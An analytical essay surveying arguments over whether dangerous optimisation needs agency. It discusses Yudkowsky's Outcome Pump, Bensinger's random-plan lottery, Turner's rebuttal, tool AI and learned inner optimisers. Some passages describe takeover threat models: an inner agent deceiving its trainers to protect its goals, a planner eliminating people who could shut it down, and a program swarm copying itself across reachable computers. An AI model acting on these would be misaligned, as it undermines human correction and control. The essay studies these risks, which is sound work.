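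Wentworth uses "general-purpose search" to mean a process that takes a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan. Another commenter asked why he didn't just call it planning. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* lists planning as one of the three parts of an agent, along with a representation of values and a world model. A general-purpose search already does the planning and, outside toy problems, needs the world model. It lacks only values of its own, which the problem statement supplies from outside. So a really capable search is much closer to an agent than a timetabling program is.

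### Power without intelligence

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. A process can therefore have great optimisation power but little intelligence if it can visit enough states. An extreme case is a process that shuffles a pack of cards at random until the pack is sorted. This takes about 8 × 10^67 shuffles on average, and the result counts as 226 bits of optimisation.

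The other two sorting programs show that efficiency alone is not enough for intelligence either. The neighbour-swapper needs at most 2,652 comparisons, while the merger needs at most 249 if it divides the pack as evenly as possible. No method that works by comparing cards can guarantee fewer than 226, because each comparison has two possible answers and so yields at most one bit. The merger comes close to this limit because somebody who understood sorting had already worked out the method. It can do nothing except sort, so it lacks the breadth that Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence requires.

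An unintelligent search need not visit a vast number of states if its designer knows the domain and builds in shortcuts beforehand. In an open domain, where nobody knows in advance which shortcuts will work, the search has to either discover them or run a vast number of trials, as natural selection does.

Many people instead use "intelligence" to mean understanding, or having a model of how things work. Nearly every search in a model has this in a thin sense. The timetabling program contains a description of the school week, though it hardly understands schools. In a fuller sense, understanding means predicting the consequences of actions across a wide range of situations, including new ones. None of the sorting programs does this, so optimisation as such doesn't require it.

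A search for a cancer cure probably does need understanding to succeed soon. Clinical trials take years, so nobody can run a billion of them at random. Testing that many treatments requires a model accurate enough to trust. Understanding also reduces the number of states worth testing. NicholasKees and janus cite the finding that chess masters remember positions better than novices because they see groups of pieces as single units. Their advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. The masters' concepts exclude most possible arrangements of the pieces, which helps only because those arrangements don't occur in real games.

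The understanding can come from outside the search, though. Demski mentions engineers who train a network to control a robot inside a physics simulation. The people who wrote the simulation understood the physics, and the training procedure only adjusts numbers. So fast, powerful search in an open domain very likely depends on intelligence, in the sense of modelling, somewhere in the process, but this doesn't settle whether anything involved is an agent.

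### The case that agency matters

Some critics think it is misleading to separate agency from optimisation power. A reader summed up *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* as the view that agency is "orthogonal" to optimisation power, meaning that either can vary without the other, and Veedrac accepted the summary as reasonable. Another commenter called the claim "clearly false for any reasonable definitions of agency and optimization power", mainly because one has to think while carrying out a plan as well as while making it. On this view, it is a mistake to imagine a system that works out every step in advance and needs agency only to carry the steps out. A single line of code might separate a system that answers questions from one that acts in some theoretical limit, but that limit is a poor guide to real systems.

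Veedrac replied that the system in the essay produces one good step at a time, given what has happened so far, rather than a finished plan. Veedrac thinks that this skill differs from carrying out the steps or wanting them carried out. For example, someone who whispers moves to a chess player has the skill without touching a piece.

Both are partly right. The adviser and the player together steer the game, respond to surprises and try to win, so the pair is agent-like even if the adviser is not. But "orthogonal" is too strong, because two properties can vary separately and still be strongly related, as height and weight are.

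The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outperform tools, systems that only supply information for people to act on. Agents have a commercial advantage, he argues, because a tool has to wait for a person at every step. He also argues that a system will get better answers if it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to compute.

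Demski describes the same thing inside ordinary search algorithms. Each test takes computing time, so deciding what to test next is a control problem, and some algorithms build a model of the scores to help them decide. This supports Gwern's point about efficiency. It doesn't show that the system must have goals in the wider world, because an algorithm can choose its next test well while dealing only with numbers. The distinction between choosing tests well and having such goals is less clear when the system has to order laboratory experiments to get the missing data.

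Dovetail's *Agents are dangerous* gives reasons to think agents are the more dangerous kind of optimiser. An agent's general-purpose search can aim at anything its world model can express. If the model comes to include the agent itself, the agent may find that a better design would serve its current values, which would give it a reason to rebuild itself. Dovetail adds that it is very unclear how far this applies to systems that are only roughly agents.

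### Three claims that need separate evidence

Optimisation does not *logically* require agency. This is the easiest claim to establish, and the sorting programs are enough to do so. Dovetail agrees that even an ideal optimisation process need not be an agent. The claim is false only if "agent" is defined as anything that optimises coherently.

A separate claim is that great optimising power in open domains does not require agency in practice. Sorting cards is not evidence for this claim. Natural selection is, but it took an immense number of trials, and Gwern's argument suggests that faster methods will tend to involve choosing actions. The claim seems plausible for a search that is given its goal and model, but doubtful for one that has to gather its own information.

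Whether danger requires agency is a separate question. Veedrac thinks it does not, and points out in a comment under the essay that being an agent doesn't make a dog dangerous. A commenter objects that most extremely optimised outputs are harmless. The length of a piece of wood measured to the nearest atom, for example, is harmless even if the capabilities needed to measure it are not. Veedrac replies that the number is safe because its domain is so narrow.

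The kind of danger may still depend on what is inside the system. Demski thinks a powerful controller without internal search could go badly wrong, but not by explicitly planning to behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. He adds that nobody understands such systems well enough to be confident. Veedrac concedes that people can more easily refrain from optimising the wrong things when there is no agent.

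## Thought experiments about the space of plans

Three well-known thought experiments are meant to show that a search can be dangerous without an agent, because the danger lies in the plans themselves. Each replaces the mind that would normally choose a plan with something mindless: a time machine, a list or a lottery. The conclusion each time is that the plan would probably still be a disaster.

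### A time machine that grants wishes

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a pocket device called the Outcome Pump. A tiny time machine inside it resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user specifies heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. The device does this without understanding anything or breaking any law of physics.

The user can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset. Suppose the pump resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails. The odds then go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general,

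new odds = natural odds × ratio of the chances of escaping a reset

A man in a wheelchair has one of these pumps, and a fire has trapped his elderly mother in a building. The pump doesn't accept English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. He shows it a photograph of her and sets it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre.

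The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it almost always triggers a reset, which is supposed to ensure that the user is happy with whatever happens. But the user might fail to press it for other reasons, such as a burning beam falling on him before he can reach it.

Yudkowsky then tries to repair the wish. If the man forbids outcomes that scatter the building over a large area, his mother falls out of an upstairs window and breaks her neck. He can forbid that too, but each ban covers only one kind of accident. The man objects to the gas main exploding because he can foresee that it would kill her, not because he has a rule against such explosions. He also cares about burns and trauma, and he would accept the death of the family dog, though he would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

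The argument has three premises: the wish leaves out most of what the man cares about, some outcomes score well while ruining what it leaves out, and the pump is likely to produce one of those outcomes. The first two are convincing, but the third depends on numbers that the story doesn't give.

Suppose that without the pump there is a 1 in 100 chance that firefighters carry the mother 20 metres from the centre, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. If the man asks only for her to be outside, both outcomes qualify, and the rescue remains a thousand times more likely than the explosion. Now suppose he asks for distance from the centre, and every extra ten metres makes an outcome ten times more likely to escape a reset. The explosion moves her 80 metres further than the rescue does, so its odds relative to the rescue rise by a factor of 100 million, making it 100,000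 times more likely than the rescue.

Neither wish mentions that she should be alive. The modest one probably works anyway, because people who get out of a burning building in the ordinary ways mostly get out alive. The pump starts from the probabilities of what would have happened naturally, and a modest wish leaves them mostly unchanged. Yudkowsky is right that no such wish is guaranteed to work, but how often one goes wrong depends on how much it changes those probabilities.

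The pump's power is also limited, because it breaks down before producing an outcome that is too unlikely. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking down on each run, it can't reliably produce anything much rarer than that, so its optimisation power is about 30 bits.

In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the story because people were citing it as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human values. He says the story is about how much information it takes to specify those values, which concerns the goals an AI would need, not what it could predict. The distinction is sound, because a pump with a complete guide to human ethics in its memory would still blow up the building if its settings referred only to distance.

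### A list and a lottery

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon paraphrases Wentworth's thought experiment about a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans are useless. Among those that might work, most acquire resources and most involve consequentialism, which is a fairly simple and effective way to achieve almost anything. Most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to people, because human values are complicated and respecting them takes a lot of extra specification. The list itself does nothing, and the hard part is finding a plan on it that cures cancer without being hostile to human values.

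Inferring unfriendly plans from complicated values requires another premise, about how likely a working plan is to respect each value. Suppose a good cure has to respect twenty independent things that the criterion doesn't mention. If a working plan has a 50% chance of respecting each one, about one working plan in a million respects them all. If it has a 99% chance, 82% of working plans do, even though the values are just as complicated. Aspirin cures headaches without anyone having to specify human values, because swallowing a tablet changes almost nothing else in the world.

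The extra premise is that plans for hard goals make large changes to the world. A commenter on the dialogue explains that such changes, made for unrelated reasons, are likely to kill people, who survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and atmospheres and need food they can digest.

In his MIRI essay, Bensinger imagines a lottery that draws a plan at random from all the plans that could be written in a formal language, weighted by length. All we know about the chosen plan is that it would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation (a high-speed computer simulation of a brain). Bensinger thinks that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

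He gives three reasons. The first is that a goal this hard usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. The other two come from instrumental convergence. The plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes threats. People are a resource, and they are also a threat because they could build a rival AI. He claims only that the vast majority of successful plans are lethal, not that all of them are.

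The first reason shows that a successful plan would create dangerous abilities, but not that it would cause harm. The argument depends mostly on the second reason, especially the phrase "as many as possible".

### A toy count

Suppose there are a million possible plans. A hundred of them achieve an easy goal, and five of those do serious harm. Ten achieve a hard goal, and nine of those do serious harm.

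| Goal | Plans that achieve it | Harmful ones | Optimisation power | Chance that a random passing plan is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 5 | 13.3 bits | 5% |
| Hard | 10 | 9 | 16.6 bits | 90% |

These chances are the same whether a kind person, a program or a lottery machine draws at random from the plans that pass, so in this sense the danger lies in the plans the search finds.

But the rise from 5% to 90% is an assumption. Nothing in the count explains why the harmful share should grow as the goal gets harder, and one could just as easily assume that none of the ten plans does any harm. All three thought experiments depend on whether real goals resemble this table, and nobody has counted the harmful plans for a real goal.

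Drawing the plan at random is also an assumption. Someone with Wentworth's ranked list might instead take the top plan, which can reverse the results. If the one harmless plan for the hard goal is the most likely to work, they will always choose it. If the five harmful plans for the easy goal are the most likely to work, they will always choose a harmful one, even though 95% of the plans that pass are harmless.

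Both assumptions fit into one formula:

odds of harm = (harmful plans ÷ safe plans) × w

Here w is the probability that the searcher picks any given harmful plan divided by the probability that it picks any given safe one. A random draw has w = 1, so the odds of harm for the hard goal are 9 to 1. If a searcher is nine times as likely to pick a given safe plan as a given harmful one, the odds are even. If it is 81 times as likely, the chance of harm falls to 10%. Critics of the thought experiments sometimes dispute the counts and sometimes dispute w.

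### Why a harder goal might be worse

The way Bensinger's lottery weights plans could make the harmful share rise. He keeps only a plan that succeeds, so each plan's final weight is its starting weight multiplied by its chance of success. The usual way to favour short plans is to halve the starting weight for every extra bit of length.

Take a plan that works with probability p, and add some steps that seize resources. The extra steps can raise the chance of success to 1 at most, which multiplies the plan's weight by no more than 1/p. If they take k bits to write, they also divide its weight by 2^k. They can therefore make the plan more likely to come up only if

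k < log2(1/p)

For a plan that works half the time, the limit is one bit, so seizing resources is never worthwhile. If the plan works one time in a billion, the limit is about 30 bits, or fewer than four characters of computer text. If it works one time in 10^100, the limit is 332 bits, which is enough for a short sentence. Resource-gathering steps should therefore be rare in random plans for easy goals, but may be common in those for very hard goals, where few plans work without them.

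This supports the direction of the toy count but gives less support to "as many as possible". Once a plan works 90% of the time, taking over the rest of the planet to reach 99% makes it only 1.1 times as likely to come up in a random draw. A search that maximises the chance of success would still choose the takeover for those nine points, whatever else it involved. One reader of the essay similarly saw no reason why lethal plans should dominate a draw that conditions only on success. On the other hand, a plan has to specify any restraint, and "take everything" is a shorter instruction than "rent two laboratories and then stop".

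Another critic thinks the shortest successful plans would hardly look like plans. They would be instructions like "run this odd little program and follow its output", and the program would grow into an extremely clever AI. Drawing such a plan might well be lethal, but only because the plan contained a dangerous AI, which makes the argument look circular. The critic also doubts that intuitions about such a strange space help much in predicting real AI.

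Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan kills people. He thinks short plans for very hard goals would still be lethal, and that whether they work by building an AI is secondary. His reply defends the narrow claim about pressing the button well. It gives less support to the wider claim that the danger has nothing to do with agents, because if he is right, the typical plan does its damage by creating something that may well be an agent.

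### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo substituted eight other tasks for "cure cancer" in the dialogue. Three of them are chess, the Riemann hypothesis and taking over the galaxy. He thinks the dialogue's argument very likely fails for a fourth, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's. It is harder to say whether the argument works for the other four: founding a billion-dollar company, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States and solving the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people want).

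If an argument also implies that chess programs are dangerous, it must be missing a premise. In terms of the toy count, Ngo is asking what share of plans is harmful for each task, and the dialogue gives no way to work this out.

A commenter on the dialogue proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis seems hard but is just as isolated, so a safe system could probably prove it. Starting a large company is hard and very entangled with the world. Ngo agreed that this made sense, except for where the line between safe and dangerous tasks falls. He asked why danger should begin at this level of difficulty and entanglement, rather than with tasks half or ten times as tricky. He was also suspicious of where Yudkowsky seems to draw the line, because most people can't do the tasks beyond it but Einstein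 can.

The poem example shows that entanglement depends on how success is judged as well as on the task. If a poem is judged by people's reactions, manipulating the readers might be easier than writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's. A commenter who raises this possibility doesn't expect it to happen but finds it hard to be sure.

Another commenter suggests that once a task is hard enough, any AI that can do it can also think of ways to betray the people who built it, though nobody knows the exact threshold. A specialised program might make a billion dollars by playing the stock market well, but building a real product and selling it in an established industry requires outwitting competitors, which is fairly close to outwitting people in general. Somebody else proposes an easier way to reach a billion dollars: start a modest software firm, then destabilise the government and cause hyperinflation.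 This plan technically meets the criterion, which sets no minimum value for a dollar.

The suggested threshold is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on whether the system can think of betrayal. The list of plans was supposed to let the argument work without such facts about the system.

Several people defended the original reasoning by arguing that powerful optimisation is dangerous even in chess. An arbitrarily powerful optimiser whose only goal was to beat the grandmaster might amass computers to check its moves, armour its servers and drug its opponent. In another version, the machine tells its user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the user knows about his affair and loses on purpose.

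Ngo accepts all this about an arbitrarily powerful optimiser but thinks it doesn't answer his question, which is what the *first* AI able to do a given task will be like. A highly intelligent agent would misbehave at almost any task, so its misbehaviour at chess is very weak evidence about whether chess requires such an agent. He compares this to watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans took over without proving it, because human intelligence is directed more at building civilisations than at mathematics. An AI could have the opposite strengths and do groundbreaking science well before it was any good at taking over the world.

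A commenter objected that people may have failed to prove the hypothesis simply because few of them were interested in it. A fairer comparison would include a history in which proving it was humanity's main goal. The objection weakens the example, but not Ngo's general point that two tasks can be equally hard on some overall scale and still require different strengths.

### What a plan is made of

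A chess program can't drug anybody because all it can output is a move. One critic of the dialogue extends this point to medicine by imagining a search for a cancer cure that covers only chemical mixtures a doctor could inject. In theory, one of these contains microscopic robots that seize power and do research until they find a cure. But that mixture must be vastly rarer than ordinary drugs, because so many of its parts would have to fit together, and a search would have to model much of human society to discover that it works. The typical bad result would be a mixture that kills the patient as well as the cancer.

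Now suppose the search covers computer programs that will run on a server. A program can't treat anyone until it gains some influence over people and equipment. Every plan that works therefore involves some power-seeking, which makes extensive power-seeking a much smaller step.

The disease is the same in both searches, so the harmful share must depend on the interface (the set of things the search is allowed to output) as well as the goal. This is a serious problem for Bensinger's claim that the danger is "in the task itself", but not for a weaker claim that hard tasks are dangerous when tackled through a very general interface. The critic adds that general interfaces have enormous economic value, so people will keep building them.

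Some tasks may be impossible to do through a narrow interface. A commenter under the dialogue argues that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. If a research project consists of twenty successive experiments with ten possible results each, a complete plan has 10^20 branches. Scientists avoid this by doing one experiment at a time and thinking about what happened. In the commenter's terms, a *reasoner* is a way of compressing a plan, because "do some science and digest the results" replaces all the branches that never come up.

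A machine asked for a plan to do something very hard can therefore respond in four ways. It can report that it found no plan, or run out of memory and time. It can produce a plan that includes a reasoner, which people then have to make safe. Or it can ask for fresh observations and suggest one step at a time, in which case the machine is the reasoner. The commenter allows that a cancer cure might be an exception, since an absurd amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

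This supports Wentworth's claim that most workable plans for hard goals involve consequentialism. It also makes his list a less clear example of danger without agents, because many plans near the top would contain something that responds to events in pursuit of a goal.

The participants then argued about whether a book could replace a reasoner. They imagined God writing a chess book of normal length for a beginner who has to play Magnus Carlsen. One participant was very confident that Carlsen would still crush the beginner, who can't calculate as far ahead or remember as many openings. Another thought a perfect book might teach a hundred new concepts that make positions much easier to judge, and pointed out that an author who could predict Carlsen exactly would need only half a page to list the winning moves. The first participant accepted this for a sealed and fully predictable match but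 doubted it for a real one, where Carlsen's moves might depend on the games he had played before. Whether a book could replace a reasoner therefore depends partly on how predictable the world is, and a fixed plan for curing cancer would face the same difficulty with biology.

### Who does the drawing

Alex Turner (2026) raises a more basic objection in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Turner, whose doctoral research was on the origins of instrumental convergence, argues that Bensinger has confused it with something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most *goals* make similar actions useful. Bensinger claims that most *plans* that achieve a hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence". Evidence for the claim about goals, including Turner's own theorems, doesn't automatically support the claim about plans.

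His main point is that "most plans" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a probability distribution over plans, and that any such choice is an assumption about how an AI selects plans. To separate what the world determines from what the chooser determines, he imagines standing in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas, with time for only one. The doors make it impossible to eat both fruits, whatever he wants, but they don't determine which one he eats.

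The world also determines what Turner calls the alignment tax, the amount by which the chance of success falls if a search considers only safe plans. If the best plan works 90% of the time and the best safe plan works 70% of the time, the tax is 20 percentage points. For a goal that no safe plan can reach, such as torturing everyone forever, the danger comes from the task itself. If the tax is zero, any danger comes entirely from how the AI chooses a plan. When the tax is between these extremes, an AI that looks only for success won't accept a lower chance of success in exchange for safety, while another might keep searching until it finds a plan that is both safe and good.

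By "psychology" Turner means anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its search algorithm. A commenter points out that this is a probability distribution over behaviours and needn't involve any decision-making. On this definition, a lottery machine has a psychology. Turner's conclusion is therefore compatible with the view that a mindless search can be dangerous. It only rules out inferring the danger from the set of plans alone, without knowing w.

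A commenter defends Bensinger with a thought experiment about two containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. When the door closes, each side will have very nearly half of the particles. In principle, a device could track the particles and open and close the door until one side had more than 55% of them. The usual result is still correctly explained by the fact that hardly any arrangements of the particles are so uneven.

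The example works because practically every way of closing the door gives the same result, a nearly even split of the particles. With 100 particles, more than 55 would be on the left about one time in seven. With 10,000, more than 5,500 would be on the left less than one time in 10^23, and a real container holds vastly more particles.

In the toy count, by contrast, a modest preference for safe plans is enough to overcome a ratio of 9 to 1. If the ratio were a million to one, a searcher would have to favour each safe plan by a factor of a million to get even odds, which amounts to about 20 bits of selection for safety. The machine with the informative display opened its twenty-switch lock, also a 20-bit result, in 21 tries. But a search for safe plans has no such feedback unless somebody can build a reliable test of safety.

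The commenter doesn't claim to know whether the space of plans is like the gas, but objects that Turner shows only that a safer distribution is possible in principle, which nobody had denied. Turner accepts as reasonable the weaker conjecture that optimising hard for success may, by default, produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so common. If that is true, Bensinger has most of what his argument needs, but the claim is now about how people build AI.

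### Whether training samples at random

Bensinger thinks that machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. He argues that people trust ambitious plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human minds, which share a great deal of machinery that AI systems lack. He concedes in a footnote that neither random plans nor human plans are a particularly good approximation of machine-learning systems.

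Training on human text doesn't reassure him much. A system can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being a cloud. He isn't sure that systems like GPT could ever achieve whole-brain emulation. If they could, he expects that most ways of imitating people so well would involve a complex and alien optimisation process.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope called the comparison with random sampling "wildly wrong", and a long argument followed in the comments under MIRI's essay. Engineers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its errors. They usually use stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters in whichever direction seems to reduce the errors fastest. One commenter argued that this method tends to find simple solutions because it reduces error as much as possible for each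 unit of distance from where the parameters started. On this view, it doesn't pick at random from all the networks that perform well.

Others replied that random sampling can itself favour simplicity. Suppose eight settings of a tiny network all fit the training data, and six of them compute the same simple function while two compute complicated ones. Picking a setting at random gives the simple function three times in four. One commenter cites research that randomly reset a network until it happened to perform well, and found biases among solutions quite similar to those of gradient descent. Bensinger's lottery also explicitly favours simplicity, since it weights plans by length.

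This reply justifies the word "random" but doesn't show that the plans would be dangerous. Another participant points out that a short plan isn't the same as a plan from a simple network. A fairly simple model of people and the world might produce long, considerate plans, because describing everybody's interests takes many words, but describing a habit of consulting people perhaps takes far fewer.

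Pope's better argument is that any training process counts as random sampling from *some* distribution, so no prediction follows from that description alone. Anyone predicting doom has to say which plans the distribution favours and how it differs from the distribution that human learning produces. He sees no reason why length in a formal language should describe gradient descent well, or any better than it describes a human brain.

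An opponent asked whether it was enough that the two distributions differ. Pope thought it wasn't, because people's brains differ too, and patients whose brain hemispheres have been disconnected don't turn into aliens with hostile values. Pope added that training on human data gives networks some human-like tendencies. A more sympathetic critic suggested that Bensinger drop the formal languages and argue instead that human plans have special features that come from biology and culture, and that artificial networks will differ from people in these features far more than any two people do. The critic thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects this to turn out well.

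The most optimistic participant described large language models as "extremely human". They learn from human writing, pick up human biases and, by this account, develop internal representations like those in the language areas of the brain. The objection was that the same argument would apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which could learn from the same data with a similar objective and still represent the world in a completely different way. The optimist didn't accept the objection but agreed that thinking alike isn't enough for safety. Two agents with exactly the same picture of the world may have different goals and kill each other over them, and people are often at odds even though their brains work in much the same way.

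This participant was hopeful because human writing contains plans and value judgements as well as facts, so a model that learns to imitate it can absorb some of the values too. Another reader argued that if somebody asks a predictor how a human would do something and follows the answer, the plan comes from the set that humans would use, which is very different from the set of all plans that work.

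This is the best reason in the exchange for thinking that w favours safe plans in systems trained on text. It is strongest for tasks that people already know how to do. Bensinger argues that in novel science nearly everything a user wants from an AI lies outside its training examples, and no human has written down a plan that achieved whole-brain emulation. If a company then rewards the model for successful plans, training also makes those plans more likely, whether or not a person would have thought of them.

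## Systems that search and propose but do not act

A dangerous plan harms nobody until something carries it out, so one simple precaution is to build a powerful search, have it print its best answer, and let people decide what to do next. Writers on AI risk call such a system an *oracle* or a *tool*. An oracle only answers questions, though it may be an agent whose goal is to answer them. A tool is supposed to have no goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to a book by Bostrom, gives calculators as examples of oracles that are already superhuman at one narrow task.

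### Google Maps and the last instruction

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for AI tools in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation that became MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can ignore it or change the settings.

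Karnofsky divided the work of an AI into two steps. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then executes the action, whereas a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can turn an agent into a tool by changing the second. He saw no reason to expect trickery from a tool, because neither step includes getting its advice accepted.

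He also sketched a program that predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the action with the highest score. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky objects that no real planner works like this. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. On harder problems, the answer depends on which solutions a method tends to generate, as well as on how it scores them. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Rubik's Cube. By his count, researchers took 30 years to write a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves, which nobody can do unaided. A planner that improved on such work would have to do original research and write its own programs.

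The sketch therefore leaves four hard parts unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding good plans without trying them all, and explaining those plans. An agent needs the first three as well, so Yudkowsky thinks building a safe tool would take almost the same skills as building a safe agent. This is a good argument that tools are hard to build well, but it doesn't show that they are as dangerous as agents. Yudkowsky also admits he hasn't made much progress in saying precisely what is gained when a human approves a suggestion.

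### Two points of failure

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom assumes that a powerful tool would work by searching, and he names two points at which it could fail. One is the solution the search returns, which may meet the user's criterion in a way the user never intended, as happened when the timetabling program handled the Latin lessons. If most working plans for hard goals are harmful, worse unintended solutions will be common, although somebody still has a chance to reject them.

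The other failure would happen while the search was still running. A sophisticated search has to manage its own data and computing time, so it may contain a planner whose only job is to find a solution before the deadline. Acquiring more computers would help with that job, and so would getting rid of anyone who might switch the machine off. Bostrom worries that the planner could devise and take such steps before the system had produced any output for people to review.

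One reader of the book replied with the example of a constraint solver, a program that finds values meeting a list of requirements. The reader could pause the solver, examine its state and predict exactly what it would do next, though not what answer it would reach, and was confident that no agent would emerge. Solvers manage their own searches by choosing which variable to try next, but their options don't include renting another computer. The reply is convincing for solvers, but the reader thought that less transparent searches, such as those using neural networks, might be different.

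Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, discuss a related worry about networks, which they attribute to Yudkowsky. To predict a person's actions accurately, a program may have to choose what to think about. Some part of it may then come to pursue accuracy as a goal and try to take over more computers. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would first need to model its choices as affecting the outside world. Throughout training, those choices have affected only the calculation it belongs to. A model in which they affect nothing else fits the evidence as well as one in which they affect the world, and it is simpler because it doesn't have to explain how a choice made inside a chip could change anything outside. The program may therefore know a lot about the Earth without treating the Earth as something it can change.

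The argument seems sound for a predictor that runs, prints its output and stops. It does not cover a search that orders its own laboratory tests, because each test result it received would be evidence that its choices have effects outside the computer.

### A request for paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a fictional text predictor whose builder has tried to avoid every known danger. It has better intuition than any human, but it has no wants and no memory, and it can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time. It doesn't know what day it is or who it is working for.

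The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short program, which would do three things:

1. Ask the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, ask the model to write code that carries it out.
3. Run the code.

The user reads the program, realises that it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders, and decides not to run it.

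Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed. (The version printed in the essay misspells a variable, so step 2 would leave out the idea.) It might have ordered far too many paperclips. Or one of the calls to the model might have produced a suggestion to fix the poor coordination between the pieces by telling later calls how much time was left. Code for doing this would have to recreate the program that launched it, and the new version could then be modified further. In this last scenario, copies spread to every computer that the user's command history shows how to reach. One branch starts keeping its results in a database, becomes much better organised than the others and shuts them down. The model is no cleverer than before, because all the improvement is in the programs around it.

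The model never needs to want paperclips or become an agent. Its training made it good at answering questions, and a program that pursues the user's goal is a good answer. The story therefore shows how a system that isn't an agent can produce one. The three-step program is barely an agent, since it tries every idea instead of choosing between them by their expected effects, but the later versions do choose that way.

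Veedrac concedes that the user can decline to run the code, and that declining would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the code run. But similar dangers arise even when the user restricts the model. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it suggests using a different model. If it may only advise on running a paperclip factory, it helps to invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions. If it may only improve existing technology, better computers let somebody else build a dangerous AI.

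The most speculative part is the takeover by the swarm of programs, which requires a great many ten-second thoughts to correct errors faster than the errors accumulate. The three-step program was a better guess about the future. In 2023, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* looked back at Karnofsky's forecast that advanced AI would normally take the form of tools, and one respondent was surprised that AI systems had become so general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". By 2026 companies were routinely running language models in loops, and some of these agents had caused real incidents. People built the loops because they were useful, so relying on users not to run them seems unwise.

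### Searches that find searchers

An agent could also appear inside the system that gives the answers. Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of its parameters, and each setting is in effect a different program. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues point out that the program training selects may itself perform a search.

Suppose engineers train a network to make timetables for thousands of schools. The network might learn a compact routine that tries out timetables internally and scores them by its own criterion, which the engineers never see. If every school in the training data starts at nine, a routine that avoids gaps between lessons may produce the same timetables as one that finishes the day as early as possible. The two could produce different timetables for a school that is allowed to start at noon.

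Hubinger and colleagues compare training that produces an inner searcher with evolution, a search that produced humans, who search for ways to reach their own goals. In the most worrying case, the inner searcher is an agent that understands it is in training. It gives the right answers so that training won't change its goals, and pursues those goals later. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that this might happen.

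Critics doubt that training favours systems that search internally. One points to AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft extremely well, probably without evaluating many possibilities before it acts. A defender of the idea replied that a collection of learned habits couldn't design a steam engine without a long period of trial and error, whereas people designed one without generations of selection for better engineers. If that is right, internal search is more likely for new kinds of problem than for familiar ones.

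Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt the deceptive version when the network is learning to imitate people. First, the inner agent would have to believe in a world that continues after the next adjustment to its parameters, but nothing in training makes that belief useful. Second, the agent could not protect itself. To do well in training, the network must contain a part that works out what a human would do, and the agent would only approve the result, which takes no intelligence. Training would therefore tend to replace the agent with something simpler or more useful.

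The second reason is persuasive for imitation, where the agent's scheming adds nothing to the score. It is much weaker when a network is rewarded for completing long tasks, because the agent's planning may earn the reward. Cohen and Hutter limit their argument to imitation and note that the examples in the 2019 paper concern reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

### Services, imitators and scientists

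Drexler proposes a large collection of AI services, each performing a limited task, instead of a single general agent. The collection can still be very general because one of the services develops new ones. His example of a safe service is translation, which could become superhuman without becoming dangerous. He also argues that strong optimisation can make a system safer by constraining what it does. Any effort a translator spends on other things is wasted, so optimising it harder for translation should remove that effort.

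This is plausible for tasks with a precise criterion, and it is a useful correction to the idea that more optimisation always means more danger. It helps less when the criterion omits something important, because harder optimisation then makes the omission more harmful. Drexler accepts that services bring many risks. They could help people build dangerous agents or empower criminals, and researchers still need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging. His proposal also depends on superintelligent services arriving before self-improving agents. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Drexler expects somebody to build such an agent eventually, and hopes that the services will by then be available to detect and contain it.

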